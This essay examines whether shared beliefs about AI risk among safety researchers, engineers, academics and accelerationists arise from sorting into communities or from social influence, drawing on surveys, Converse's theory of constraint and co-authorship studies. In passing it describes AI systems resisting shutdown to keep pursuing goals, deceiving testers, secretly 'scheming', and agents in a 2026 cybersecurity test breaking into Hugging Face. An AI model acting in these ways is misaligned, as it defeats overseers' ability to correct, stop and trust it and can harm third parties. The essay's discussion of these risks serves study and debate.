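# Sorting and social influence as causes of clustered beliefs about AI risk

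## What sorting and social influence mean for beliefs about AI risk

Views about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to come in belief packages, which are sets of views on separate questions that the same people tend to hold. Knowing one view in a package helps to predict the others. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe usually also expects very capable systems soon, doubts that people could switch them off, and wants companies to slow down. Someone who dismisses the danger tends to disagree on several of those points. Typical beliefs also differ between social groups, such as staff at safety organisations, engineers at AI companies, university researchers and technology investors.

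Beliefs about AI risk could cluster in two ways. People with different views or temperaments may end up in different communities without anyone changing their mind (sorting), or a community may change what its members believe (influence).

### The questions and the communities

Five questions about AI risk come up repeatedly. When will AI match or exceed people at most intellectual work, a level called artificial general intelligence (AGI)? Will such systems have goals of their own? Could people switch them off? How likely is a catastrophe, a probability insiders call "p(doom)"? Should development slow down? An answer to one question does not settle the others. For example, a person can expect AGI within five years and think it harmless, or expect it in fifty years and still want to slow development.

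Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe span nearly the whole possible range. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Field also surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, who rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements match questions in the list above.

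| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off a misbehaving AI | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

On the fifth question, most safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", while industry respondents were more divided. The safety column may not be representative, because safety researchers made up only 9.3% of respondents, about ten people at most, and most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. The academics and engineers average close to the midpoint, which could mean that they hold mild views or that their strong views cancel out.

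The safety non-profits grew out of two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalism is an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, and its members try to reason with less bias. Effective altruism uses evidence to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Its early projects were charity evaluation and a pledge to give away a tenth of one's income, according to AFP's *Effective Altruism*. Catastrophic risk became a major cause later. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the field that followed as a small world of shared donors, friends, colleagues and partners. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of those donors. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats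 the overlapping circles as a single "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

People in the same community can disagree about AI risk. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic for the city's AI safety scene where one guest wanted a complete stop to advanced AI and another thought better cybersecurity would help a lot. According to Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a piece hostile to both sides, the leaders of several safety non-profits have accused Anthropic, the AI company most closely associated with safety, of exploiting that reputation.

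Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. They employ many safety researchers as well as people who ship products. Their leaders often warn of catastrophe and then argue that responsible firms must build the technology first, a combination that the publication Transformer calls "safety-washing".

Academic machine learning researchers developed the field's basic methods, and for years they rarely took talk of extinction seriously. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the topic as "very fringe". That has changed, and safety research is now popular with students.

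Researchers in AI ethics study existing harms, such as biased systems and a lack of accountability for them. Many object that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from those harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined authors from the same camp. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. Some of that figure results from the method, because Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share the keywords of any paper they write together.

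Accelerationists believe AI should develop as fast as possible. Their best-known movement, effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), began in 2022 among pseudonymous writers on Twitter, and investors such as Marc Andreessen took it up. Its supporters generally consider the risk of extinction negligible and trust competitive markets more than regulators.

These groups differ on more than how worried they are. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a debate with many perspectives, not two simple camps. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that both "boosters" and "doomers" proclaim the technology's awesome power, which many critics doubt. An accelerationist may therefore agree with people who are worried about AI on how powerful it will become, but disagree with them on whether to slow down.

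### Routes to the same package

Several paths could lead a hypothetical doctoral student, Mara, to hold the full cluster of worried beliefs about AI risk and work at a safety non-profit.

Someone who works on AI risk may have held all her views about it before she met anyone in the field. If she read widely, made up her mind, and applied for the job because she agreed with the people offering it, she shares her colleagues' views because of sorting. Attrition is the opposite process, in which members who do not fit leave. If three sceptical colleagues resign in her first year, the remaining staff become more alike even though nobody has changed their mind.

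Or perhaps she was indifferent when she arrived. Someone in a reading group shows her the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. She looks for a flaw, doesn't find one, and changes her mind. This is persuasion, which is influence through arguments and evidence.

In another version, Mara hears no new argument. People she admires take it for granted that AGI is near, the subject comes up every lunchtime, and her next grant depends on a reviewer who thinks the same. After a year the view feels obvious. This is social reinforcement, influence that works through approval, trust, repetition or career interest. It can involve deference, which means adopting another person's estimate because of who they are, without checking their reasons. If a respected colleague puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Mara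 starts giving 20% too, she has set aside her independent impression, the figure she would reach from her own assessment before adjusting for what others think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety experts in interviews for their independent impressions, with as little deference to others as they could manage. If Mara's colleague had copied someone else, who had copied someone before that, all of them ignoring their own evidence, their agreement would be an information cascade, and the later members would add no information.

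Two beliefs can also go together because a third factor causes both, even without a community. Mara, for example, may have believed since her teens that intelligence is a general ability with no ceiling at the human level. That premise would lead her both to expect powerful AI and to doubt that people could control it. A temperament, such as a taste for long chains of speculative reasoning, could also cause both views.

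On a survey form, every one of these Maras would tick the same boxes.

Sorting and social influence also lead people to the other packages of beliefs. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' old attitude to alignment, the study of how to make AI act on human values, with the suspicion one feels towards "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion". A student in a department with that attitude had a social reason to dismiss alignment before hearing any argument about it. A founder who raises money from accelerationist investors may pick up their optimism, or may have approached them because he already shared it.

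Real cases are rarely as clear as Mara's. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. In the version that spread through the press, what he saw at work had alarmed him, which would make his a case of a changed mind. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, claims that Coxon belonged to a group of worried activists before he joined either of his employers, which would make it a case of sorting. Goertzel is a critic of the movement, though, and reconstructed the events from outside. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026) that effective altruism's turn to AI had put him off at first and that he had been "totally wrong". He clearly changed his mind, but his remark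 doesn't show whether arguments, fellow members or the progress of AI itself changed it.

### Three sources of constraint

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, asked what holds a person's political opinions together. He called the binding force "constraint" and measured it by how well one of a person's opinions predicts the rest. A belief package is tight when constraint is high and loose when it is low. Constraint can also operate over time, when a change in one belief forces a change in another. Converse identified logical, psychological and social sources of constraint.

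Logical constraint is the narrowest. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget balance all at once. For AI, suppose a person gives a 10% chance that AGI exists by 2040. That person cannot also give 30% to a catastrophe caused by AGI by 2040, because the second event requires the first:

P(catastrophe from AGI by 2040) ≤ P(AGI by 2040)

People can still break such rules, because they notice the conflict between two ideas only when they think about them together. Converse noted that Americans who favoured more welfare services were also keener on tax cuts. He also described an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire, without telling the students that they were connected. When the students answered it again a week later, their replies were measurably more consistent. So people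 who think about AI risk all day should have more closely linked beliefs about it than people who do not, even if they never speak to each other.

Psychological constraint comes from what Converse called "crowning postures", broad outlooks that make many specific beliefs seem to follow. He used the Shakers, a plain-dressing sect that lived apart from the world, to show how loosely an outlook can be tied to specific beliefs. A visitor who knew the Amish would have expected the Shakers to shun machines, but they prized labour-saving devices and built a prototype of the washing machine. In the AI debate, one outlook treats future systems as software and another treats them as something closer to a new species. Field's respondents fell into two clusters roughly along this line. Either outlook makes it feel as if a single answer settles whether AI will have goals, whether it can be switched off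 and whether it could cause a catastrophe, but these are separate questions. A tool with no goals could still help someone build a biological weapon, and a system with goals could turn out to be easy to shut down.

Converse thought the social sources mattered most, and he described two. The first is social position, which can be a common cause of several beliefs because people in the same position share interests and information. For example, an engineer who works with unreleased models and owns shares in the company may expect AGI soon because of the models and oppose a pause because of the shares, without inferring either view from the other.

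The second social source is the way ideas spread. Most people receive their belief system in "packages" rather than building it themselves, and many learn "what goes with what" without learning why. In Field's survey, safety researchers agreed much more than academics that some AIs may deserve moral concern (4.29 against 3.29). Someone who thinks of AI as a new kind of agent might well conclude that its welfare matters. But a newcomer might instead notice that people in the field who worry about being able to switch an AI off also take AI welfare seriously, and adopt both views. Converse expected sympathetic followers who learn ideas this way to agree more closely on the details than they would if each had worked out the implications alone.

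Converse's ranking of the sources of constraint may not carry over to AI. He contrasted the general public with political elites who think about politics constantly, and full-time AI researchers resemble the elites. Political scientists also have not settled whether constraint comes from principled reasoning or from social pressure, and *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup, 2022) revisits the question.

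### Why the cause matters

Ten people who reach a conclusion independently are much stronger evidence for it than one person and nine who copied them. Suppose each person, working alone, gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and the two answers start out equally likely. One "yes" then moves the odds that "yes" is correct to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to one. Ten independent people who all answer "yes" move them to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to one. If nine of the ten copied the first, the odds stay at 1.5 to one.

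Real communities fall somewhere between. For numerical estimates there is a standard formula: if *n* people are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, their average is worth as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a hundred people and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about nine. At 0.3 it is about three.

Sorting also makes the number of believers a less reliable guide to the truth, but for a different reason. A group that attracts only people who are already convinced will be unanimous whether or not they are right, even if each member reasoned independently. If a thousand people looked into AI risk and the hundred who were convinced joined the group, the relevant evidence is that one in ten was convinced, but members don't see the nine hundred who weren't. Persuasion is less of a problem because when many competent people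 check an argument and find no fault, their agreement is some evidence that it is sound, although they may all have missed the same flaw.

Sorting and social influence don't make a belief false. People often acquire true beliefs from teachers, friends and employers, and most people who accept that the Earth orbits the Sun took somebody's word for it. Arguments about AI often overlook this. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations with ties to effective altruism, AFP reports. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces the past jobs, donations and funders of people behind an open letter that called for slower development. Where such ties are real, they are a reason to count fewer independent voices than there are signatories. They have no bearing on whether an AI system would resist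 shutdown, and neither do an accelerationist's investments or a professor's embarrassment at a topic his colleagues find silly.

### Five explanations and three questions

Five explanations compete, though most people who favour one allow some role to the others:

1. People reason their way to a view first and join a community afterwards.
2. Communities collect people who already agree, through recruitment, friendship and temperament, and lose those who do not.
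3. Funding decides who can join and who can afford to stay.
4. Members defer to one another, and information cascades narrow the range of opinion.
5. People trust their own group on every question at once, and this trust ties together beliefs that have little to do with each other.

Three questions distinguish these explanations. One is whether people's beliefs about AI risk are more strongly correlated than individual reasoning would produce. If people only reason, their beliefs should correlate only as much as logic and shared premises require, whereas deference and group trust should strengthen the correlations. Sorting alone moves people between communities without changing the correlations in the whole population.

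It also matters whether people change their minds after a debate, an attempt at persuasion or a few years inside a community. Explanations based on social influence require such changes, while sorting can bring together people who already agree.

The hardest question is how to tell sorting from persuasion, since both can produce the same group of people with the same views. The difference lies in what those people believed before they joined the group.

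## The view that people reason first and join afterwards

The simplest explanation for the belief packages is that people reach them by reasoning. A person forms a view of what advanced AI will be like, works out what follows from it, and later takes a job or finds friends among people who came to the same conclusions. On this view, safety non-profits are full of worried people because people who were already worried chose to join them. Their conclusions can be wrong, and they can have learned the arguments from others, but the explanation holds only if arguments and evidence produced their beliefs before they joined.

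### From one premise to a whole package

Suppose someone believes that future AI systems will be agents with goals of their own. An agent has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot pursue its goals once it is off, so this person cannot count on people being able to stop it. The system's goals then have to be right before it becomes powerful. But engineers train a modern AI on large amounts of data and test the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and a system capable of deceiving its testers could pass with the wrong goals. If such a system could also do irreversible damage, its makers might get only one attempt. Anyone who accepts this argument will probably want companies to slow down.

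Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99%, took most of these steps on the Lex Fridman podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) reconstructs his argument from the transcript. He argued that people poorly understand the training process that produces AI, that no test can rule out deception, and that a single failure could be fatal. He concluded that developers would have to pause until they could prove their systems safe, but added that a worldwide pause was not feasible.

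The premise about goals implies nothing about when AGI will arrive, so an argument for short timelines needs a further premise, such as the idea that engineers can keep scaling up general intelligence.

The sceptical package can start from the premise that AI is a tool, like other software. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the package in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they are not calling AI trivial. Their argument depends on how technologies spread. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes four stages: new methods, such as language models; products, such as a code editor that uses one; early adoption of the products; and wider adaptation to them. He stresses that a model's good test score does not show that anyone will find a product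 built on it useful.

If AI's effects arrive gradually, firms and governments have time to find faults and fix them. A tool has no goals that would lead it to resist, so people can stay in control without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the essay's policy conclusion that governments should reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected developments. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, for example by increasing inequality. In a later clarification, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They kept "normal" because they doubted that the shorter title would show they were arguing against the belief that AI is an exception to the usual rules.

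Accelerationists can also reason their way to a package of beliefs. On Fridman's podcast, Marc Andreessen argued that nobody can test the claim that AI will destroy humanity, so the claim is speculation rather than science. He also found it contradictory, because it requires a system to be capable of destroying the world but so limited that a bug could derail it. Someone who accepts these arguments and expects large benefits from AI has little reason to accept any delay.

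A shared premise can make beliefs correlate even among people who never meet. In a hypothetical population, half the people think AI will be an agent. Of these, 80% doubt that an off switch would work and 80% want a slowdown. In the other half, both figures are 20%. Within each half, the two opinions are independent. Across the whole population, a person who doubts the off switch then has a 68% chance of wanting a slowdown, against 32% for a person who trusts it. The opinions correlate without anyone influencing anyone else, because the premise about agents is a common cause of both.

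The premises don't strictly determine the policies, though, and some people accept one part of a package while rejecting another. A critic who calls the tool premise "deeply wrong" in *AI is Not Normal Technology* still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but for almost the opposite reason, because AI is so powerful that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* replies to someone who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far, but who expects dangerous abilities to emerge quickly in fields such as biology and hacking and thinks this justifies limits on what companies can release.

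Mixed positions like these are easier to explain if people check each step than if they adopt whatever their group believes. But two examples do not show how common such people are.

### What podcast guests disagree about

If two people reason their way to opposite conclusions, there should be a step where their reasoning diverges. Truong and colleagues looked for that step in 463 episodes of Fridman's podcast, recorded between 2018 and April 2025. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third compared their output and produced a final version. The models classified each premise as a fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or moral judgement.

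On extinction risk, the models identified 26 optimistic conclusions and 43 pessimistic ones. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one gives 1,118 pairs, and the models classified 1,072 of them as containing a real disagreement. For each of these, they identified the root, the earliest clash that did not depend on any other. Because some types of premise are more common than others, Truong and colleagues compared the roots with a baseline. If 30% of the premises in the paired arguments are causal, for example, about 30% of the roots should be causal by chance.

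Disagreements were rooted in causal claims, forecasts and definitions more often than the baseline predicted. The central dispute was whether an advanced AI system will do what its designers intend or develop properties that nobody designed. Values played little part, since both sides treated extinction as bad. In arguments about jobs, the two sides disagreed over whether the history of earlier technologies is a guide to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor rest their case on a similar question. In a revised version of the study, Truong and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and again traced the dispute to causal claims and forecasts.

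These results fit the view that people reason first. Evidence can change people's minds about causal claims and forecasts, and a guest who doubts one of them has a reason to doubt the conclusion. Guests also distinguished between risks. In the revised version, about one in six of the conclusions that touched on several topics expressed different attitudes (optimistic, neutral or pessimistic) towards different topics. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine, for example, was more worried that AI would be unreliable or misused than that it would be too capable.

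The method has trouble finding a single starting point for a disagreement. In the first version, the models traced the dispute between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun to one factual question, whether people can control advanced AI at all. The revised version, applied to the same two interviews, found three starting points. LeCun expected AI to improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, thought that good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and said that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy rejected all three points, partly because an existential failure allows no second chance. Both accounts are plausible, but they differ on where the disagreement starts, which is what the study tries to find out.

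The finding about values is weaker than it looks. In the first version, guests left more than 90% of the moral premises unstated, and the models filled them in on the assumption that each argument was coherent. If a model supplies "human extinction is bad" for both speakers, they could appear to agree even if they differ on, for example, how much present benefit they would give up to make extinction slightly less likely. Two people who checked a later version of the models' output found no invented content, but they were checking whether it represented the arguments correctly, not what the guests privately valued.

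The guests were also mostly famous, and about 88% of them were men. In the first version, media and policy figures were more pessimistic than academics, and technology executives were somewhat less pessimistic. Reasoning alone could explain this if people in different jobs see different evidence, but so could sorting or career interest. The study cannot show which explanation is right, and Truong and colleagues make no claim about where the differences came from. They also do not assume that the guests were sincere.

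### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

People who changed their minds before they joined anything are better evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods used to train modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but that language models had changed his mind. They had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but contained far more knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that their way of learning might be better than the brain's. Copies of a digital model can also share what each has learned almost at once, which people cannot do.

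Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, also changed his view after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He had thought human-level AI was at least decades away, but came to expect it within five to twenty years. In an essay on his website in August 2023, he wrote that he had then read more safety research and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also wrote that it was painful to think his life's work might do great harm, and that this pain tempts researchers to look away. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI.

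Both men came to their new view late in successful careers, in a field that had mostly dismissed it. Their professional interests and pride in their work gave them reasons to reject it. Social reinforcement is therefore a poor explanation for why they changed their minds, although it might help explain why they have stayed worried. Bengio did not reason entirely independently, because some of the arguments that convinced him came from safety researchers, but those arguments persuaded him before he joined the researchers.

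LeCun is the natural comparison. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio and saw the same models appear, but he was not alarmed. On Fridman's podcast, he said that language models lack the built-in guardrails he would put into a different type of system, designed around explicit objectives. Someone who expects that other type to be the important one will learn less about the future from ChatGPT than Hinton did. LeCun also worked for Meta at the time, so his job and his premises both favoured the same conclusion.

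Researchers who famously changed their minds are also a poor sample, because nobody knows how many others looked at the same evidence in 2023 and quietly kept their old opinion.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 everyone in the debate received some of the same new evidence at about the same time. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same month, staff at AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within days and used the same phrase, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a similar statement that month.

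Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted the industry's claims, still denied in September that OpenAI's newest model was AGI. He could deny this and still be concerned about the break-in, since a system does not have to be AGI to attack a company.

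Common evidence explains some of this. Altman knew what OpenAI's own agents had done without hearing it from Amodei. But if each leader had reacted only to the break-in, their statements should have come soon after it and in their own words. They came about two months later and close together, and two of the three leaders used the same phrase. Altman was plainly responding to Amodei, though that does not mean Amodei persuaded him. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so a leader who was already convinced in July had a reason to wait for a competitor to act first. Leaders of frontier companies had also been warning of catastrophe for years, so in September they may have changed the policy they were willing to endorse in public more than their beliefs about the danger.

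The split between people whose views shifted and those whose views did not is also hard to interpret. Someone who sees AI as a tool can blame the break-in on a badly secured test, while someone who sees AI as an agent can treat it as an early example of the behaviour they feared. Both can reason sensibly from their own premise and end up no closer together, but the result would look the same if each listened only to their own side.

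### Missing arguments and borrowed reasons

People can reason well and still go wrong if they have heard only half the arguments. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, objects that selection affects which arguments about AI risk people discover and pass on. A defender of the reasoning view can answer that some selection affects every widespread claim, and that people can still judge the arguments, though more slowly. People have debated AI risk for decades, with committed advocates on both sides, so someone who has heard one side can look up the other. An imbalance of effort also matters less as a debate gets older. If one side has ten times as many people looking for arguments, that affects who finds the tenth argument much more than who finds the thousandth.

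The same answer applies to sceptics and accelerationists. According to a note to readers in *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay's goal is "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and it does not reply to counterarguments point by point. Readers who want those replies can find them elsewhere. But they will find only the arguments that somebody bothered to develop, and many people never search because nobody around them doubts the conclusion.

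A harder problem is that people give reasons for their beliefs whatever caused them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no. If Fridman interviewed the Mara who absorbed her colleagues' views over lunch, she would give him the shutdown argument and believe that it had convinced her. An academic who once avoided the subject out of embarrassment could just as sincerely cite a lack of evidence.

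A coherent argument, or a sincere memory of being convinced by one, cannot establish that someone reasoned before joining a community. A record made at the time is better evidence. Hinton told *The New Yorker* in 2015 that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, so his memory is not the only evidence for the change he described in 2023. Most people who work on AI risk, or who dismiss it, left no such record before they joined their communities.

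## The view that communities collect people who already agree

A community can become almost unanimous without changing anyone's mind, because people who already agree with its members are more likely to apply, get in and stay. Unlike the view that people reason first, this explanation doesn't depend on where their beliefs came from. One newcomer may have formed them by working through the arguments alone and another by reading a lot of science fiction as a child, and both will fit in equally well.

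The best reason to take sorting seriously is that slight preferences can compound into broad agreement without anyone winning an argument or giving in to pressure. Suppose half the engineers in a city worry about AI, and they are twice as likely as the other half to apply to an organisation, 1.5 times as likely to get in if they apply, and 1.5 times as likely to be there five years later if hired. These factors multiply to 4.5, so about 82% of the remaining staff will be worried, even though no single step looks like an effort to exclude the unworried.

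### Who applies, who gets in and who leaves

Benjamin Schneider, an organisational psychologist, described these steps in *The People Make the Place* (1987). He argued that an organisation's character comes mainly from the kinds of people in it, rather than from its structure or rules. A founder's goals attract people with similar inclinations (attraction), existing members choose recruits who seem to fit (selection), and people who fit badly leave (attrition), so the staff become more alike over time. Schneider thought this could be dangerous, because a very uniform organisation may struggle to adapt to change.

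Tests of the model give it mixed support. Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and Organizations*, compared personality tests from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations and found that managers resembled their colleagues, even after allowing for differences between industries. Employers have trouble changing an adult's personality, so sorting is a more likely cause than influence. *Do People Make the Place?* found less support for the attraction step. It studied people choosing between job offers from the same two organisations. Those who chose different employers differed in their need for achievement, but not in any of the other needs measured. Both studies concern personality, which is harder to change than beliefs about AI.

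People can be drawn to a safety non-profit years before they apply for a job. Transformer reports that many prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and his long Harry Potter fan fiction with helping bring them into the field. When these organisations hire, they often prefer people they know. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for a research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that a stranger was "literally a random person from the internet" and that choosing someone he already knew was much easier. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a writer has to earn the trust of existing members, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. Because acquaintances tend to share views, hiring through them selects for belief indirectly, even though nobody in these examples asks for an applicant's p(doom). Employees who stop believing in the mission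 also lose one of their main reasons to stay.

AI companies select first for people who are willing to build the technology. Anthropic also holds a "culture interview", which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another person wrote on an anonymous workplace site that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer. This is selection on values, but it works only if people answer honestly, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

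University departments may lose worried people simply because academic publishing is slow. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years might feel there is no time to write papers. If such people leave for companies and non-profits, the academics who remain will on average expect AGI later, even if nobody in the department has argued about it.

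Schneider's model can also describe an accelerationist circle, even though the circle has no formal admission process. The AURA Lab, a university research group, applies Schneider's stages to online communities by looking at who feels welcome, who gets in and who quietly leaves. Many effective accelerationists identified themselves by adding "e/acc" to their names on Twitter. Someone who thinks AI needs a strong regulator has no reason to add the label, and a member who comes to think so can delete it. People who drift away from an online circle rarely announce it, so the circle can seem to have had less disagreement than it did.

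### Belief, temperament and persuadability

In a hypothetical example, three people join the same reading group on AI safety, and a year later all three are worried about AI. Ana already expected a catastrophe when she joined. Ben had no view about AI, but he enjoyed long theoretical arguments and was willing to follow one to a strange conclusion. Chloe had no view either and no special interest in theory, but she found the argument that an AI would resist shutdown decisive the first time she heard it.

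Only Ana fits the simplest kind of sorting, in which people already hold the belief when they arrive. Ben's temperament explains why he came, but something else must have changed his mind afterwards. An argument persuaded Chloe, and sorting explains why the group includes her rather than the many people who heard the same argument and weren't convinced.

If communities attract people who already share their beliefs, newcomers should arrive giving the same answers as veterans, and years of membership should make no difference. If they attract people with a shared temperament, members should also resemble one another on subjects unrelated to AI. In a group that attracts lovers of theory, many members should have elaborate views on moral philosophy. An accelerationist circle that attracts people who enjoy risk should be unusually relaxed about nuclear power or experimental drugs. If communities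 attract people who are easily persuaded, newcomers should change their minds soon after first hearing an argument, and the same argument should convince a much smaller share of people chosen at random.

The history of effective altruism counts against a pure version of sorting on belief. Its early members concentrated on causes such as malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation. People who joined to buy malaria nets did not join because of their beliefs about AI. When the movement turned towards AI, either new members with different beliefs arrived or old members changed their minds, and probably both happened. Members in both periods may have shared a temperament, since someone who accepts an unusual argument for giving a kidney to a stranger may also be open to an unusual argument about AI.

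People can also end up in an AI company or a sceptical department because of their temperament. An engineer who enjoys making things work and distrusts arguments she cannot test may find talk of superintelligence tiresome long before she meets colleagues who feel the same. The same temperament could explain both her choice of career and her scepticism.

### Filtered arguments

Communities can select arguments as well as people. Nuño Sempere argued in 2023 that people inclined to believe in the danger of AI had spent years searching for arguments and polishing them. They tried the arguments on one another, kept those that worked and dropped the rest. Newcomers hear only the arguments that were kept, which are impressive partly because so many people looked for them. Sempere still considered the risk important but objected to treating catastrophe as nearly certain.

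A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the truth favours neither side, and the apparent strength of each new argument is drawn at random from a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 arguments will be about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) stronger than a typical one, and the best of 100 about 2.5. The side that searches ten times as hard will therefore tend to have a clearly stronger best argument, even though its case is no better. The gap shrinks slowly as both sides search more, and is still about 0.6 standard deviations between the best of 1,000 arguments and the best of 10,000. Real arguments are not random draws, however, and a single fatal flaw can defeat one no matter how carefully its supporters have refined it.

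Some research on AI deception may have a similar problem. Transformer quotes researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the failed attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. A small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers that claimed to find scheming, and the critics worried that people who already feared rogue AI would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The critics also took the risk seriously and wanted better experiments.

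A related argument circulating on the effective altruism forum concerns the complaint that sceptics "haven't engaged with the arguments". Suppose the case for AI risk takes five rounds of discussion, and each round convinces 80% of the people who hear it, while the other 20% lose interest and leave. Out of 1,000 people who start, 410 hear the fifth round and 328 accept it. Believers then outnumber sceptics by four to one among people who heard all five rounds, even though two-thirds of the original 1,000 were not convinced.

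The believers will also feel unusually secure. Each sceptic left over a particular objection, and 80% of the people who heard the relevant round thought that objection failed. So every sceptic appears to have made a mistake that most informed people can see. This would happen whether the conclusion was true or false. Most people who finish a physics degree accept quantum mechanics too, and they are right to, but physicists can also point to experiments whose results do not depend on who finished the course.

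Beliefs also affect who chooses to build AI. An engineer at a frontier company has usually accepted that powerful AI is achievable, that rivals will build it anyway, that her employer is a better choice than those rivals, and that she will do more good inside the company than outside it. Anyone who rejects one of these claims has a reason not to apply. Most people who work on the most capable models think it is right to build them, but this selection makes their agreement weak evidence that it is right. Agreement among safety researchers is weak evidence of danger for the same reason.

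Companies may differ in which beliefs they select for. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he compared it with OpenAI, where he had also worked, in a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He said people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. If he is right, OpenAI has room for people who doubt the danger, while Anthropic mostly contains people who accept both the danger and a particular argument for racing.

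Companies can filter which arguments they publish as well as whom they employ. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for publishing claims about how good AI would be than claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided some projects because they didn't expect to get permission to publish. An outsider who reads only what the company releases will find the optimistic case better developed than the pessimistic one, while a newcomer to LessWrong may find the opposite.

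### Who writes papers with whom

If researchers sort themselves into camps, their choice of collaborators should reflect the division. Roytburg and Miller found this pattern in their co-authorship network, where 83.1% of ties stay within AI safety or within AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for work in either field, using keywords and then a language model. The network covers only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the resulting set.

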